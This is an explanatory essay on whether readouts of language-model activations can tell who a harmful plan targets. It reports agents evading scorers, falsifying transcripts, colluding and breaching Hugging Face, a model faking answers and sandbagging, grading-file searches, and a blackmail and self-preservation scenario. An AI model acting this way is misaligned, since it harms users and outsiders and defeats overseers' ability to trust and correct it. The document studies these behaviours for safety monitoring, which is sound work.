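# Identifying the intended victim of harmful plans from model internals

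## What can be read from a language model's internals

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and those numbers back into text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what the numbers represent, can find patterns in them that are associated with deception, manipulation, concealment or sabotage, sometimes when the model's written output shows no sign of these. Such a pattern can alert an auditor to a harmful plan, but there is little direct evidence on whether it also identifies the victim, the party the plan would harm.

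The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model (Anthropic, 2026), describes an episode from training in which the model searched a file system for files related to the scoring of its task. A monitoring pipeline flagged the transcript because an internal signal labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search, and the model did eventually find files with the grading criteria. The pipeline takes the signal's highest value in each transcript and flags the transcript if that value reaches the 99th percentile of a calibration set. An auditor who receives the flag can see which concept was active and where in the transcript, but not who is being manipulated. It could be whoever relies on the grade, or a user who wanted the task done honestly. There may also be no victim, if the signal responds to sly behaviour of any sort.

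### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, a transformer, the standard architecture for these models, keeps a vector called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a fixed matrix can convert it into a prediction of the next token. The layers in between do the model's computing, and most interpretability research focuses on them.

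An activation is the value of such a vector at one position and layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, in that they carry the content of the model's processing but are hard to decode. A readout is any method that turns an activation into something a person can read.

Many readouts assume that concepts correspond to directions, called features, in the space of activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption and a second one, that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to fit in more features than the activation vector has dimensions. If so, the individual numbers in the vector mean little by themselves.

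A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b a constant vector, each d the direction of one feature, and each f the strength of that feature, which is never negative. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so almost every f is zero on any given token. A feature is active, or "fires", when its f is above zero. The output is a list of the active features and their strengths. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

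A probe is narrower because it scores only one property. The researcher picks the property, collects activations from texts that have it and texts that lack it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. A probe for deception does not identify who is being deceived unless somebody trained it on examples that differ in exactly that respect. High scores also need careful interpretation. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) points out that probe accuracy can reflect the power of the classifier rather than the way the model organises the information.

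Other readouts produce lists of words. The logit lens takes the step that converts the last layer into a next-token prediction and applies it to an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues refined this into the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which ranks the words an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the J-lens list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a model whose training made it prone to writing malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick", but these words don't identify who would be tricked.

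An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions pointed to a suspicion that the user was a native Russian speaker. A word list might have included "Russian" without linking it to the user. But verbalizers also confabulate. For example, when the activation comes from a passage about a dynasty, the description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually preserve the theme but get the specifics wrong, so a description could correctly indicate a harmful plan and still name the wrong victim.

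### How a feature gets its label

Training an SAE produces directions, called features, that have no labels. To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect passages on which the feature fires (often those on which it fires most strongly), and look for what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives simple examples: a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets a label about mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets a label about misspellings. Since an SAE has thousands or millions of features, a language model usually writes the labels. A language model usually also scores each label, by trying to predict from the label alone which other passages make the feature fire.

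A label is a short summary of a feature's example texts, and it can reasonably leave out the victim when the victim differs from text to text. Templeton and colleagues list a feature for "influence / manipulation" in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its top passages include a question about how to stay on a boss's radar while working from home, the old advice about the way to a man's heart, and a line of dialogue about getting back on a bureau chief's good side. A label that named one of these targets would be wrong for the other passages.

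The harder case is a feature that encodes a particular target but gets a general label. Templeton and colleagues note that many features may represent something more specific than their visualisations show. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often different features get the same label. Among 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The average label was about three words long. These figures probably overstate the loss of meaning, since many of the repeats come from different layers of the same model, where some duplication is expected, and the most common labels concern grammar rather than intentions. Still, a feature that responds to the manipulation of users and another that responds to the manipulation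 of graders could both be correctly labelled "manipulation" in the same way.

Kim and colleagues studied more broadly whether feature labels are adequate. Three experts each categorized about a hundred features by hand from an SAE trained on the open model Gemma-2-9b, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of its 16,384 features. Only 45 to 51% of the features were classed as "well explained", though these percentages are rough because the classifier had poor accuracy. The failure categories include "missed context", where the label omits a shared topic, domain or tone, and "missed syntax", where it omits a surface pattern such as a common word ending. By far the largest group of failures was features with no coherent pattern to describe.

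A feature's label can also be broader than what the feature detects. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a social deduction game in which lying about one's faction was the easiest way to win, and all 38 models lied at least once. During such lies, SAE features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most cases, while one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. The results are preliminary and the samples small. A plausible explanation is that the labels came from texts about deception, and a model may not use the same directions when it lies in a game as when it reads about betrayal. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) documents a related gap on ordinary topics. It shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on the usual test but whose sensitivity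 to new texts written to match was zero. For three of the eight, the way the new texts began may explain the result.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical analysis of Anthropic's work on features, notes that Templeton and colleagues themselves suggest treating automatic labels only as hypotheses about what a feature encodes. The label "strategic manipulation" in the Mythos Preview transcript should also be read as a hypothesis.

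### Agent, patient and binding

"The model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" contain the same words but swap the roles. In the first sentence, the model is the agent, the one who acts, and the user is the patient, the one acted on. Binding is the link, inside a representation, between an entity and its role or attribute. A representation that holds "model", "user" and "deceive" without binding fits both sentences equally well.

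Dawlah and colleagues use nearly the same pair to argue that a safety monitor that detects only the active concepts cannot distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a model whose user plans to deceive it. Word order cannot substitute for binding either, because "it is the user whom the model deceives" mentions the user first but means the same as "the model deceives the user."

Identifying the victim of a plan takes more than reading the roles in a single sentence. Suppose an agent lies to a bank clerk to empty the user's account. The clerk is the patient of the lie, the person deceived, but the victim is the user, who is mentioned only as the account's owner. To identify the victim, a method would have to recover both who deceives whom and whose loss the plan causes.

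### The four candidate victims

A harmful plan in which a language model is involved can be directed against:

- the user, who gives the model its task;
- a third party, such as a customer, a competitor or a member of the public;
- the overseer, meaning whoever checks the model: an evaluator, a grader, a monitor or the developer;
- the model itself, for instance when a web page contains planted instructions meant to hijack it.

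Users and third parties usually appear in the text through a name, a job title or a message of their own, but the overseer often doesn't appear at all. An agent can search for grading files, or clean up the evidence of a forbidden step, without the transcript mentioning the person or program that will judge the work. In these cases, a method that reads the victim from the token that names it can't identify the overseer.

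The model is hard to find for a different reason. In the user's message it is usually "you", but in the model's own reply "you" is the user. Elsewhere the only trace of the model may be the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. Anthropic applied its verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant" in that marker because the model often stores information about its coming response there. Feature labels are less helpful there. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on texts that contained no conversations in the Human/Assistant format, and several features that fire across such conversations have labels such as "dialogue" or "chat bots", drawn from interviews, scripts and forum posts. An auditor looking for a feature that represents the model as a party to a plan could easily overlook one labeled "dialogue".

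The harm may also exist only in what the model is reading. Anthropic's pipeline discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature fired because the model was only reading about the concept, or was writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Templeton and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Training a model to act as an assistant complicates this. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Assistant's reactions, including safety concerns, then appear in the J-lens word lists while the model is still reading the user's message. If a user describes how a fraudster took their savings, a fraud signal may fire, and the user is a victim, but the plan is the fraudster's. The question of the intended victim concerns plans that the model itself forms or carries out, so a readout has to show that the model is the one acting before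 the victim's identity can count as evidence against the model.

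## Why a harmful plan means something different for each victim

Suppose a company asks a language model to write its quarterly sales report, and the model counts one region twice. It later detects the mistake but leaves the inflated total in place and words the summary so that nobody has a reason to check it. A readout of the model's activations flags "concealment". That flag would be correct no matter whom the error could harm, but the right response depends heavily on who that is.

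### One hidden error, several victims

If the user is the victim, they will plan next year's spending around a false total. The model has made the job look finished even though this harms the person it works for. The user needs to know first, because the loss grows for as long as they rely on the figure. The developer then has a training problem to fix, perhaps a reward for reports that merely look complete. A developer who mistook this for an attempt to evade oversight might re-examine the model for weeks while the user kept relying on the false total.

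Now suppose the company is for sale, and the user asks the model to hide the error from the buyer. The model's fault is that it complied. This is evidence of weak refusals, but we can infer fairly little from it about how the model would treat an honest user. The people who enforce the terms of use, whoever trains the model to refuse, and possibly the police have to respond. Alerting the user helps when the user is the one losing money, but here it would tip off the culprit.

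The model might also hide the error from the buyer without being asked, because it has made closing the sale its goal. The user may then be liable for a fraud they know nothing about, and blocking their account would punish the wrong person. The developer has to deal with a model that accepts losses to outsiders in order to finish a task. Somebody also has to tell the buyer, who has no contract with the developer and no access to the logs.

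It can be hard to tell how much of a plan somebody requested. Semafor reported that in safety tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to urge a human developer to add the code to a project. The model then told people that this had been an innocent mistake. The tests measured offensive cyber skills, so the testers had asked for an attack of some kind, but the Institute called the activity directed at real people "unsanctioned". Knowing that the target was an outside developer doesn't show how much of the plan the model came up with itself.

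The model can also be the target of someone else's manipulation. For example, one of the spreadsheets might contain a planted note claiming that the auditors have approved the doubled figure and that the report should not mention it. If the model treats the note as true and follows it, the model has been manipulated, but the financial loss still falls on the user. The model's failure is gullibility rather than dishonesty, so training it to be more honest would do little good. Whoever controls the documents and tools that the model reads has to act, because otherwise the note will still be there for the next model that opens the file.

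Finally, the report may be part of a test, with the model hiding the error to get a better score. No customer loses anything, but the model has shown that it will mislead whoever checks it, so the developer and anyone who relied on its earlier test results have to respond. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes real episodes of concealment that raise this concern. Correcting only the total in the sales report would be the easiest response and probably the worst, since it would remove the visible sign of the problem and leave every earlier result unquestioned.

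### Why the overseer is a special case

Developers judge whether a model is safe largely by how it behaves in tests. If the model lies to a customer, that counts against it, but the developer can still use the test results to work out how serious the problem is. Those results are less informative if the model lies to the evaluator.

An example with invented numbers shows how much concealment can weaken a test. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe model that doesn't try to hide passes 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 95/10, or 9.5, so an even chance of safety becomes about 90%. If the unsafe model can instead recognise the test and conceal what it is doing, so that it passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06, and an even chance becomes about 51%. The test then gives almost no evidence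 of safety, and neither do last month's passes if the model could already conceal things then. Checks that the model cannot recognise or influence remain informative, which is one reason for interest in reading activations directly.

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has a separate category for deceiving the overseer, in this case the model's developer. An analysis for the California Assembly and a summary of the enacted law by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) both list four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three are defined by their outcome: death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model using deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Lying to a user or an outsider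 is not on the list by itself.

According to Brookings, developers have fifteen days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. If a flag for "deception" doesn't identify who is being deceived, it can therefore be unclear whether a legal deadline applies.

### The victim and the deceived party

The person an agent deceives may not be the person it harms, and an auditor who notices only one of them may fix only part of the problem. Suppose an agent accidentally deletes a user's files and tells the monitor that the files never existed. If the auditor notices only the lie, they might open an inquiry into the monitoring and forget that the user needs the files back. An auditor who notices only the deletion might restore the files but keep trusting the monitor, even though the agent deceived it.

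Deception can even protect people. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) studies models that respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but do not work. In one example, the open model QwQ-32B explained how to synthesise two chemicals that do not exist. The lie deceives the person who made the request and benefits the people whom that person might have hurt. It also misleads an evaluator who scores the answer, even though it was not aimed at them.

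The first experiment gave more than 80 models clearly harmful requests and three explicit options: fake an answer and give up honesty, refuse and give up helpfulness, or comply and give up harmlessness. Many chose to fake, though GPT-5 almost never did. Grok 3 mini preferred faking more strongly than the larger Grok 3 did, but the preference was not reliably related to general capability (a correlation of 0.21 across 41 models, with p = 0.18). Because the prompt offered faking as an option, these results show what models prefer when faking is suggested to them, and probably overstate how often they would come up with it themselves.

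Panfilov and colleagues then told models to write fake answers and gave them to eight automated judges that researchers use to measure jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The fakes fooled all eight judges, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

Probes on the models' activations did much better. On three open models with about 32 billion parameters each, they flagged between 99.6% and 100% of the faked answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. However, the faked answers were about dangerous subjects and the ordinary ones were not, so a probe that only detected danger would also have scored well. A second test used maths problems rewritten around harmful themes. If a model is told to fake and gets a problem wrong that it can otherwise solve, the error is very likely deliberate. The probes' F1 scores, which combine the share of dishonest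 answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, were between 73% and 96% for the same three models, but only 8% for the smallest model tested.

The probes were trained on true facts that a model stated either honestly or dishonestly, so a high score does not distinguish a lie to a would-be poisoner from a lie to an evaluator. These lies call for nearly opposite responses. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, deceives the evaluator by making the model look less capable than it is, whereas faked answers to harmful requests make it look more dangerous than it is. Given such faked answers, a developer who trusted the judges would try to fix a jailbreak that hadn't worked, and one who had only the probe's score might conclude that the model was scheming against its testers.

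### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

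For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to understand or get hold of the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for other agents' transcripts. These figures are rough because an AI system assigned the motives, METR had no time to check them carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

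The agents' goal was to fool a scorer, but the victim was a company that had nothing to do with the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even a perfect readout of whom the agents intended to hurt might have identified no one.

The agents did mention Hugging Face in their reasoning, but when considering whether they had permission. One noted that the user had authorised only the test's own server. METR found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did, and that a handful considered alerting a human but none tried. To find the victim of a plan like this one, an auditor would have to look for anyone whose property the plan uses, as well as anyone it aims to harm.

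The agents aimed their deception mostly at machines. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was always to trick the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. Attempts to mislead people were rare and weak, and the clearest were innocuous descriptions attached to malicious files. The agents worried most about the scorer, which they believed would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, and OpenAI says the agents' efforts did not improve their scores. A readout may therefore correctly identify the party a model intends to deceive even when that party exists only in the model's beliefs.

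Some agents were also targets. OpenAI describes one that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which suits a manipulated model better than a deceitful one.

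The tampering also affected the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified the record of some actions. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the same model ran about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

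OpenAI's early response shows what can happen when a company misreads such an episode. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought down an internal service. The security team treated this as a security fault, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. Another team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July fault did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The repair made sense if the problem was a weak service, but it did not stop agents that were working around their overseers. Within a week, they were inside another company's systems.

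Authorities became involved once there was a victim outside the company. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

### Is any deception disqualifying?

One objection to sorting harmful plans by victim is that a model has already failed if it deceives anyone without permission, whoever suffers for it. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, comes close to this position. Semafor quotes its rule that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Panfilov and colleagues take a similar view, even when a model fakes answers to protect the public. They grant that someone who judges actions by their outcomes could defend such lies. But they argue that transparency should take precedence, and they worry that the habit could spread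 to other situations.

METR's incident records are compatible with this view. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR (2026), in its June progress report, defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope and deception as what it did to avoid detection. Lying to users and erasing evidence both count towards the same deception score, and neither scale measures who was harmed.

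The objection holds for the first half hour after an alert. OpenAI now expects people who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and they don't need to know the victim to do that. OpenAI also estimates that its existing monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. The objection also holds for release decisions if honesty is a condition of release, except in the case of the model that believed the planted note, because that model passed on a falsehood without lying.

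A model's lies to one party may not be a good predictor of whether it will lie to others. If they were, models that fake answers to harmful requests should also do badly on general tests of honesty. Panfilov and colleagues compared models' faking rates with their results on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict their own beliefs when they have an incentive to, and found no relationship. This is some evidence against treating every lie as a symptom of the same fault, but it comes from one benchmark and a subset of the models, which is too little to conclude that lying to one party is unrelated to lying to others.

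The rule also doesn't help after the pause, when somebody has to decide whom to warn, what to retrain and which old test results to trust. METR has proposed questions for independent investigators to answer after an incident. According to The Decoder, one is whether the agent took active steps to deceive people.

### A worked example of choosing a response

An auditor has a reliable flag for concealment in the sales report and no information about the victim. The user, a third party, the overseer and the model are equally likely. Uncertainty of this kind is measured in bits, using the formula

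H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible victim. Four probabilities of 25% give 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions that the flag has left unanswered.

The table gives the cost of four responses for each possible victim. All the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Response | User is the victim | Third party is the victim | Overseer is the victim | Model is the victim |
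|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the report and tell the user | 1 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Warn the outsider and review the account | 20 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Stop the model and repeat its safety tests | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Remove the planted text and check other inputs | 20 | 20 | 100 | 1 |

The 100s reflect the assumption that continuing to trust a model that has corrupted its own tests is very harmful. If all four cases are equally likely, telling the user has an expected loss of (1 + 20 + 100 + 20)/4 = 35.25. Warning the outsider and removing the planted text have the same expected loss. Stopping the model has an expected loss of (30 + 30 + 10 + 30)/4 = 25, so the auditor should stop it. A method that always identified the victim correctly would let the auditor choose the response with the lowest loss every time, reducing the expected loss to 3.25.

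Suppose a readout raises the probability that the user is the intended victim to 70% and leaves 10% for each of the other three candidates. About 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the victim remain. The expected loss is 14.7 for telling the user and 28 for stopping the model, so the auditor should tell the user.

Suppose instead that the readout gives 70% for the user, 25% for the overseer and 2.5% for each of the other two. The auditor's remaining uncertainty is 1.13 bits, less than with the previous readout, and the user is exactly as likely to be the victim. But telling the user now has an expected loss of 26.7, compared with 25 for stopping the model, so stopping is the better choice again. With losses like these, a readout that rules out the overseer is more useful than one that only identifies the most likely victim.

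The blanket rule against deception works best when stopping causes little loss. Before release, when no customer depends on the model, stopping might cause a loss of 10 whoever the victim is. Stopping would then be better than telling the user, even with the 70/10/10/10 readout, because telling the user has a loss of 14.7. After release, the same rule could cause large losses.

The example also simplifies by allowing only one target per plan. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor would have needed to identify both the scorer as the party to be deceived and Hugging Face as the party harmed.

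## First view: a list of active concepts cannot name the victim

The auditor of the sales report needed a readout that gave more evidence for one possible victim than for another. A flat readout lists the active concepts but not how they are related. The most sceptical view is that such a list cannot identify a plan's victim, even if every label is accurate, because the same list fits plans against different people.

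### Why a sum loses the roles

The feature list from a sparse autoencoder stands for a sum, h ≈ Σ aᵢfᵢ, of directions f with strengths a. Suppose three concepts have the simplest possible directions:

- model = (1, 0, 0)
- user = (0, 1, 0)
- deceive = (0, 0, 1)

"The model deceives the user" is then (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1). "The user deceives the model" adds the same three vectors in a different order and also gives (1, 1, 1). Real directions have thousands of numbers and are not exactly perpendicular, but their sum doesn't depend on the order either.

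This could be a problem with the model or only with the list. If the activation is exactly this sum, it contains no difference between the two sentences at that position for a probe or verbalizer to recover. If the sum is only an approximation, the part it misses may contain the difference. This is realistic because the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left some of the variance unexplained. In either case, an auditor who has only the list can't tell the two sentences apart.

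The difficulty is much older than language models. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of it to work by Rosenblatt in 1961. If a network represents colours and shapes separately, a red apple with a green pear produces the same pattern as a green apple with a red pear. Neuroscientists call this the superposition catastrophe. Greff and colleagues also argue that poor binding is why neural networks fail to generalise as people do. That diagnosis predates today's language models, and a model that can correctly answer "who deceived whom?" must represent the roles somewhere. The sceptical view doesn't depend on the diagnosis, because it concerns only what someone can recover from the list of active concepts.

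Unequal strengths could in principle mark the roles. If the agent always had strength 2 and the patient strength 1, the two sentences would be (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). But strength already seems to vary for other reasons. Templeton and colleagues found that features often fire weakly on related ideas. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest that strength might also reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present. A strong "user" feature could therefore mean that the user is the agent or that the text is plainly about the user.

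### One feature for every plan

A more direct repair is a separate feature for each complete plan, such as "the model deceives the user". Suppose there are five harmful acts, and four parties that can each be the agent or the victim. Representing acts, agents and victims separately takes 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 features, while representing every combination takes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, counting acts against oneself. If the deceived party can differ from the victim, as with the bank clerk, these totals rise to 17 and 320.

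A dictionary with millions of entries has room for 320 features, but a sparse autoencoder can only learn a combination that occurs often enough in its training texts. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the harmless example that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to get a feature while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. They call such undiscovered features dark matter. Texts in which a model sabotages its own grader are probably even rarer.

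Some combinations do get their own features. Wattenberg and Viégas cite an earlier study of a small model in which researchers found one feature for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. So a dictionary could include separate features for "deception of users" and "deception of graders". But enlarging the dictionary doesn't guarantee this. In a sample of ten million tokens, roughly 2% of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary of about one million never fired, compared with 65% in its dictionary of 34 million. Templeton and colleagues call these features dead and expect better training to reduce their number, though a feature for a very rare plan would also look dead on this test.

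### Marking each party with its role

A more compact scheme gives each party two directions, one for when it acts and one for when somebody acts on it. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (Lalisse and Smolensky, 2021) uses this scheme to distinguish "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". The first sentence is represented as the sum of "cat as agent" and "dog as patient", and the second as the sum of "dog as agent" and "cat as patient".

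If four numbers represent, in order, model as agent, user as agent, model as patient and user as patient, then "the model deceives the user" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "the user deceives the model" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Each sentence is still represented as a sum of features, but the two sentences now use different features.

Lalisse and Smolensky tested the idea on brain scans of 25 people who had read sentences of this kind. They predicted the scan for a sentence by adding a pattern for its agent to a pattern for its patient, and concluded that the two patterns overlap in the brain instead of occupying separate areas. The analysis was exploratory and the effects were small, generally 1 to 2% in a task where chance accuracy is 25%. The results come from people, so they are at most suggestive about language models. The analysis also covers only one event at a time and leaves out the verb.

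Wattenberg and Viégas describe a version that a transformer could plausibly use. It applies one fixed matrix, A, to the first item in a pair and another, B, to the second:

r = Ax + By

If A and B are random rotations, the vectors for "user as agent" and "user as patient" are nearly perpendicular, so a reader who knows A and B can recover both. Attention layers, which copy information from one token position to another, do something similar, though Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the resemblance is inexact.

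Role marking fails when there are two deceptions at once, for the same reason as in the apple and pear example. If the model deceives the user while an attacker deceives the grader, the sum contains "model as agent", "attacker as agent", "user as patient" and "grader as patient", along with "deceive" twice. The sum is the same if the model deceives the grader while the attacker deceives the user. In the first case, somebody should warn the user about the model. In the second, the model's test results are worthless and the user needs protection from the attacker.

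One could also mark which deception each party belongs to. Wattenberg and Viégas sketch a general scheme of this kind, which uses fixed matrices to mark the branches of a tree and can apply them repeatedly to represent nested structures. "User as patient in the first deception" and "user as patient in the second deception" would then be different directions. This separates the two situations, but every party needs four directions instead of two, and the auditor has to know what each one means.

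### Tensor products and their cost

Smolensky proposed a more thorough solution in 1990, the tensor product. Multiply every number in the agent's vector, x, by every number in the patient's vector, y, and arrange the results in a grid:

r = xyᵀ

Let the model be (1, 0) and the attacker (0, 1) when they act, and let the user be (1, 0) and the grader (0, 1) when somebody deceives them. Each deception then puts a 1 in a single cell of a two-by-two grid. Adding the grids for the two deceptions gives:

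| | Model deceives user | Model deceives grader | Attacker deceives user | Attacker deceives grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second situation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two situations now have different representations. Role marking gave only totals, which were the same for both: the model and the attacker each deceive once, and the user and the grader are each deceived once. Multiplying the grid by the model's vector (rᵀx) shows whom the model deceives. The attacker's deception drops out because the two agents' vectors are perpendicular, leaving the user's vector in the first situation and the grader's in the second.

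The drawback of the grid is its size. If a vector has 4,000 numbers, the grid has 16 million, and adding the act as a third dimension raises this to 64 billion. Wattenberg and Viégas call the tensor product a cheat in this sense, since a network has to fit the result into a vector of the original size. Researchers have devised ways to compress the grid, but a compressed grid lets us recover the parties only approximately.

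Compression also brings back the problem of combinations. If the compression is linear, the result is again a sum of features, with one for each possible pair, so m concepts can produce up to m² features. A sparse autoencoder would have to recover "model deceives user" and "model deceives grader" as separate features, and it might miss the rare pairs. A sum of features can therefore encode who the victim is if some of the features represent relations or roles as well as single concepts.

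It is unclear whether real networks use tensor products. Wattenberg and Viégas report largely negative results from a study of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and some positive signs from recurrent networks, an older design. They think role matrices fit current architectures more easily, but describe their arguments as conjectural.

### How the J-lens produces its list

The J-lens is a good test of the sceptical view because it has produced some of the most detailed readouts of harmful plans, and each readout is a plain list of words. Gurnee and colleagues construct it in four steps:

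1. They work out how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position would change the final layer, at that position and at all later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect.
2. They average the Jacobians over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. They multiply an activation by J to estimate its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own unembedding matrix, W, which normally produces the next-token prediction, then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
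4. They rank the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

As a formula, where norm is a rescaling step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

In a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a general disposition to say a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues average in the second step to isolate the general disposition. This leaves out a party's role in a plan, which is part of the particular use. Each token gets one direction per layer, so the direction for "user" is the same whether the user is the culprit or the victim.

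Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative strengths. Each of these activations is a sum like the one at the start of this section, with words as the features, so the argument about addition applies directly.

### The blackmail test

In one case study, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario. The model, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. The table shows words from the readouts, all from before the model wrote anything. The last column is an interpretation based on the emails.

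| Position in the transcript | Words in the readout | Party in danger, judging by the emails |
|---|---|---|
| The emails about the affair | leverage, black[mail], compromise, scandal | The executive |
| The end of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked | The executive |
| The shutdown announcement | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation | The model |
| A timestamp close to the shutdown | destruction, death, shutdown | The model |
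| The last position before the reply | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution | The executive, if the words describe a plan |

None of these words names the executive. The danger switches from the executive to the model and back, and a person has to work this out from the emails. "Threat" in the third row most likely refers to what the executive is about to do to the model, while the nearly identical "threatening" in the last row most likely refers to what the model might do to the executive. "Murder" could describe an attack on the executive or the model's shutdown. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the last row as the model considering coercion, which is reasonable given the emails.

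Without the emails, the last row would also fit an assistant that reads a blackmailer's death threats against the executive and looks for a way to protect the executive. "Leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution" would all be natural concepts to find active in that case. The executive would be the intended victim in both cases, but the plan would be the model's in one and the blackmailer's in the other. "Self" and "preservation" are more informative because they suggest that the model's own survival is at stake, but they don't show whom it would harm to survive.

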